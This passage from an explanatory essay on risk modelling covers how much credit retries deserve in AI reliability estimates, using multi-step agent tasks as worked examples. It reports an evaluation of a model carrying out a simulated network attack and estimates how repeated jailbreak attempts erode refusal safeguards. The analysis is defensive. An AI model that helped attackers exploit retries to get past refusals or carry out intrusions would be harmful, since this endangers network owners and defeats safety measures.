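Suppose the bank tests 300 different requests, drawn at random from real use, once each, and sees no failures. If the average failure rate were 1 per cent, this would happen only 4.9 per cent of the time, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049. The bank can therefore say with about 95 per cent confidence that the average rate is below 1 per cent. This holds whether failures are persistent or come from unlucky draws, because each test uses a new request and a new seed.

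Running a single request 300 times without a failure shows only that p(x) for that request is probably below 1 per cent. The model could still fail on every other request the bank receives.

A mixture of the two designs falls in between. With 30 requests run 10 times each, the bank has 300 runs but only 30 chances to include a request that always fails. If 1 per cent of requests always failed, the test would miss them 74 per cent of the time. If none of the 30 requests fails, the bank can rule out only that more than about 9.5 per cent of requests always fail.

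300 single runs without a failure don't show whether a retry would succeed after a failure. The modeller can use 1 per cent as an upper limit on the failure probability for one attempt and should keep the same limit for two.

### A task with 20 steps

Agents make the choice of credit more important because they carry out many steps in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each fails 1 per cent of the time, and one failed step ruins the task. If the steps fail independently of one another, the task fails 18 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰). The harness can retry each failed step once:

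| Treatment of failed steps | One step fails | The task fails |
|---|---|---|
| No retry | 1% | 18% |
| Independent retry, every failure detected | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Second-failure probability 0.505, every failure detected | 0.505% | 9.6% |
| Independent retry, 80% of failures detected | 0.208% | 4.1% |
| Second-failure probability 0.505, 80% detected | 0.604% | 11% |

The value 0.505 is THERP's formula for high dependence with m at 1 per cent. Under that assumption the retry only halves the task's failure rate, whereas a modeller who assumed independence would expect it to fall by a factor of about 90. The dependence assumption changes the result more than the detector does. Independent retries with the imperfect detector still bring the rate down to 4.1 per cent, while dependent retries with a perfect detector leave it at 9.6 per cent.

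The harness could instead repeat the whole task after a failure. If attempts are independent, both runs would fail 3.3 per cent of the time, so retrying single steps is far better. If a step that has failed once has a 0.505 probability of failing again, both runs would fail about 10.4 per cent of the time. Retrying single steps is then only slightly better, because neither method gets past a step that the model can't do.

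The 18 per cent estimate may be too high. If a tenth of tasks have a failure rate of 10 per cent at every step and the others never fail, the average step still fails 1 per cent of the time, but only 8.8 per cent of tasks fail. Assuming independence between steps therefore overestimates the risk when the same tasks are prone to failure at every step, although assuming independence between attempts at one step can underestimate it. An undetected mistake that makes later steps harder can also push the rate above 18 per cent.

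### When the user wants the rare success

Repeating a request lowers the risk when one good result is enough but raises it when one bad result is enough, and a malicious user can retry as often as the service allows.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. If the true success rate is 30 per cent, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵).

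With only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, so the chance of at least one success in five attempts ranges from 29 to over 99 per cent. AISI later tested a newer version of the model, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 99 per cent. Attackers can also use more tokens per attempt than the 100 million AISI allowed, and AISI expects that a larger token budget would improve the results.

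The calculation assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. That was true in the test, since the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. Suppose that on a real network the defenders notice half of all failed attempts and shut the attacker out. With a success rate of 30 per cent per attempt, five attempts succeed only 46 per cent of the time, and further attempts barely raise that figure. This defence works because it makes later attempts depend on earlier ones, whereas an operator retrying an honest request tries to keep the attempts independent.

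The cautious assumption about repeated attempts is different for an attacker than for an assistant. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 per cent of attacks on average. If it always succeeds against 30 per cent of networks and never against the rest, five attempts on a randomly chosen network have a 30 per cent chance of at least one success. If each attempt instead has an independent 30 per cent chance against any network, that figure is 83 per cent. For a given average, assuming independence gives the highest risk from repeated attacks but the lowest failure rate for an assistant's retries, so using one default for both would understate one of the two risks.

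AISI ran all ten attempts on the same simulated network, so they show that the outcome varies between attempts on that network, but not how the success rate varies across networks. An attacker who can choose the target will look for a network where the success rate is high.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards that refuse harmful requests. If a model complies with a given request 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 100 independent attempts is 63 per cent. Blocking the account after 10 refusals would reduce that to about 10 per cent, as long as the attacker can't open another account. The risk model should therefore include the number of attempts an attacker can make, as well as the refusal rate per attempt.

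### When the credit should be zero

A risk model should give a retry no credit in the following cases:

- Nothing detects the failure, so nothing starts the retry.
- The retry uses the same input, the same seed and reproducible arithmetic.
- The failed attempt has already done the harm, as with an email that the customer has read.
- There is no time for another attempt. If a fraud check has to finish within two seconds and each attempt takes 1.5, a retry that would succeed comes too late.
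- Every attempt relies on the same faulty source, such as the outdated list of rates.
- An attacker chooses the input. An average over ordinary requests doesn't apply to a text that someone has written to make the model fail every time, and the attacker will keep the text that works.
- Nobody has measured how often retries fail on requests like those in use, or the measurement comes from an earlier version of the model.

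Extra copies that vote need no detector, and they can run at the same time, so a deadline constrains them less. The other cases apply to them too.
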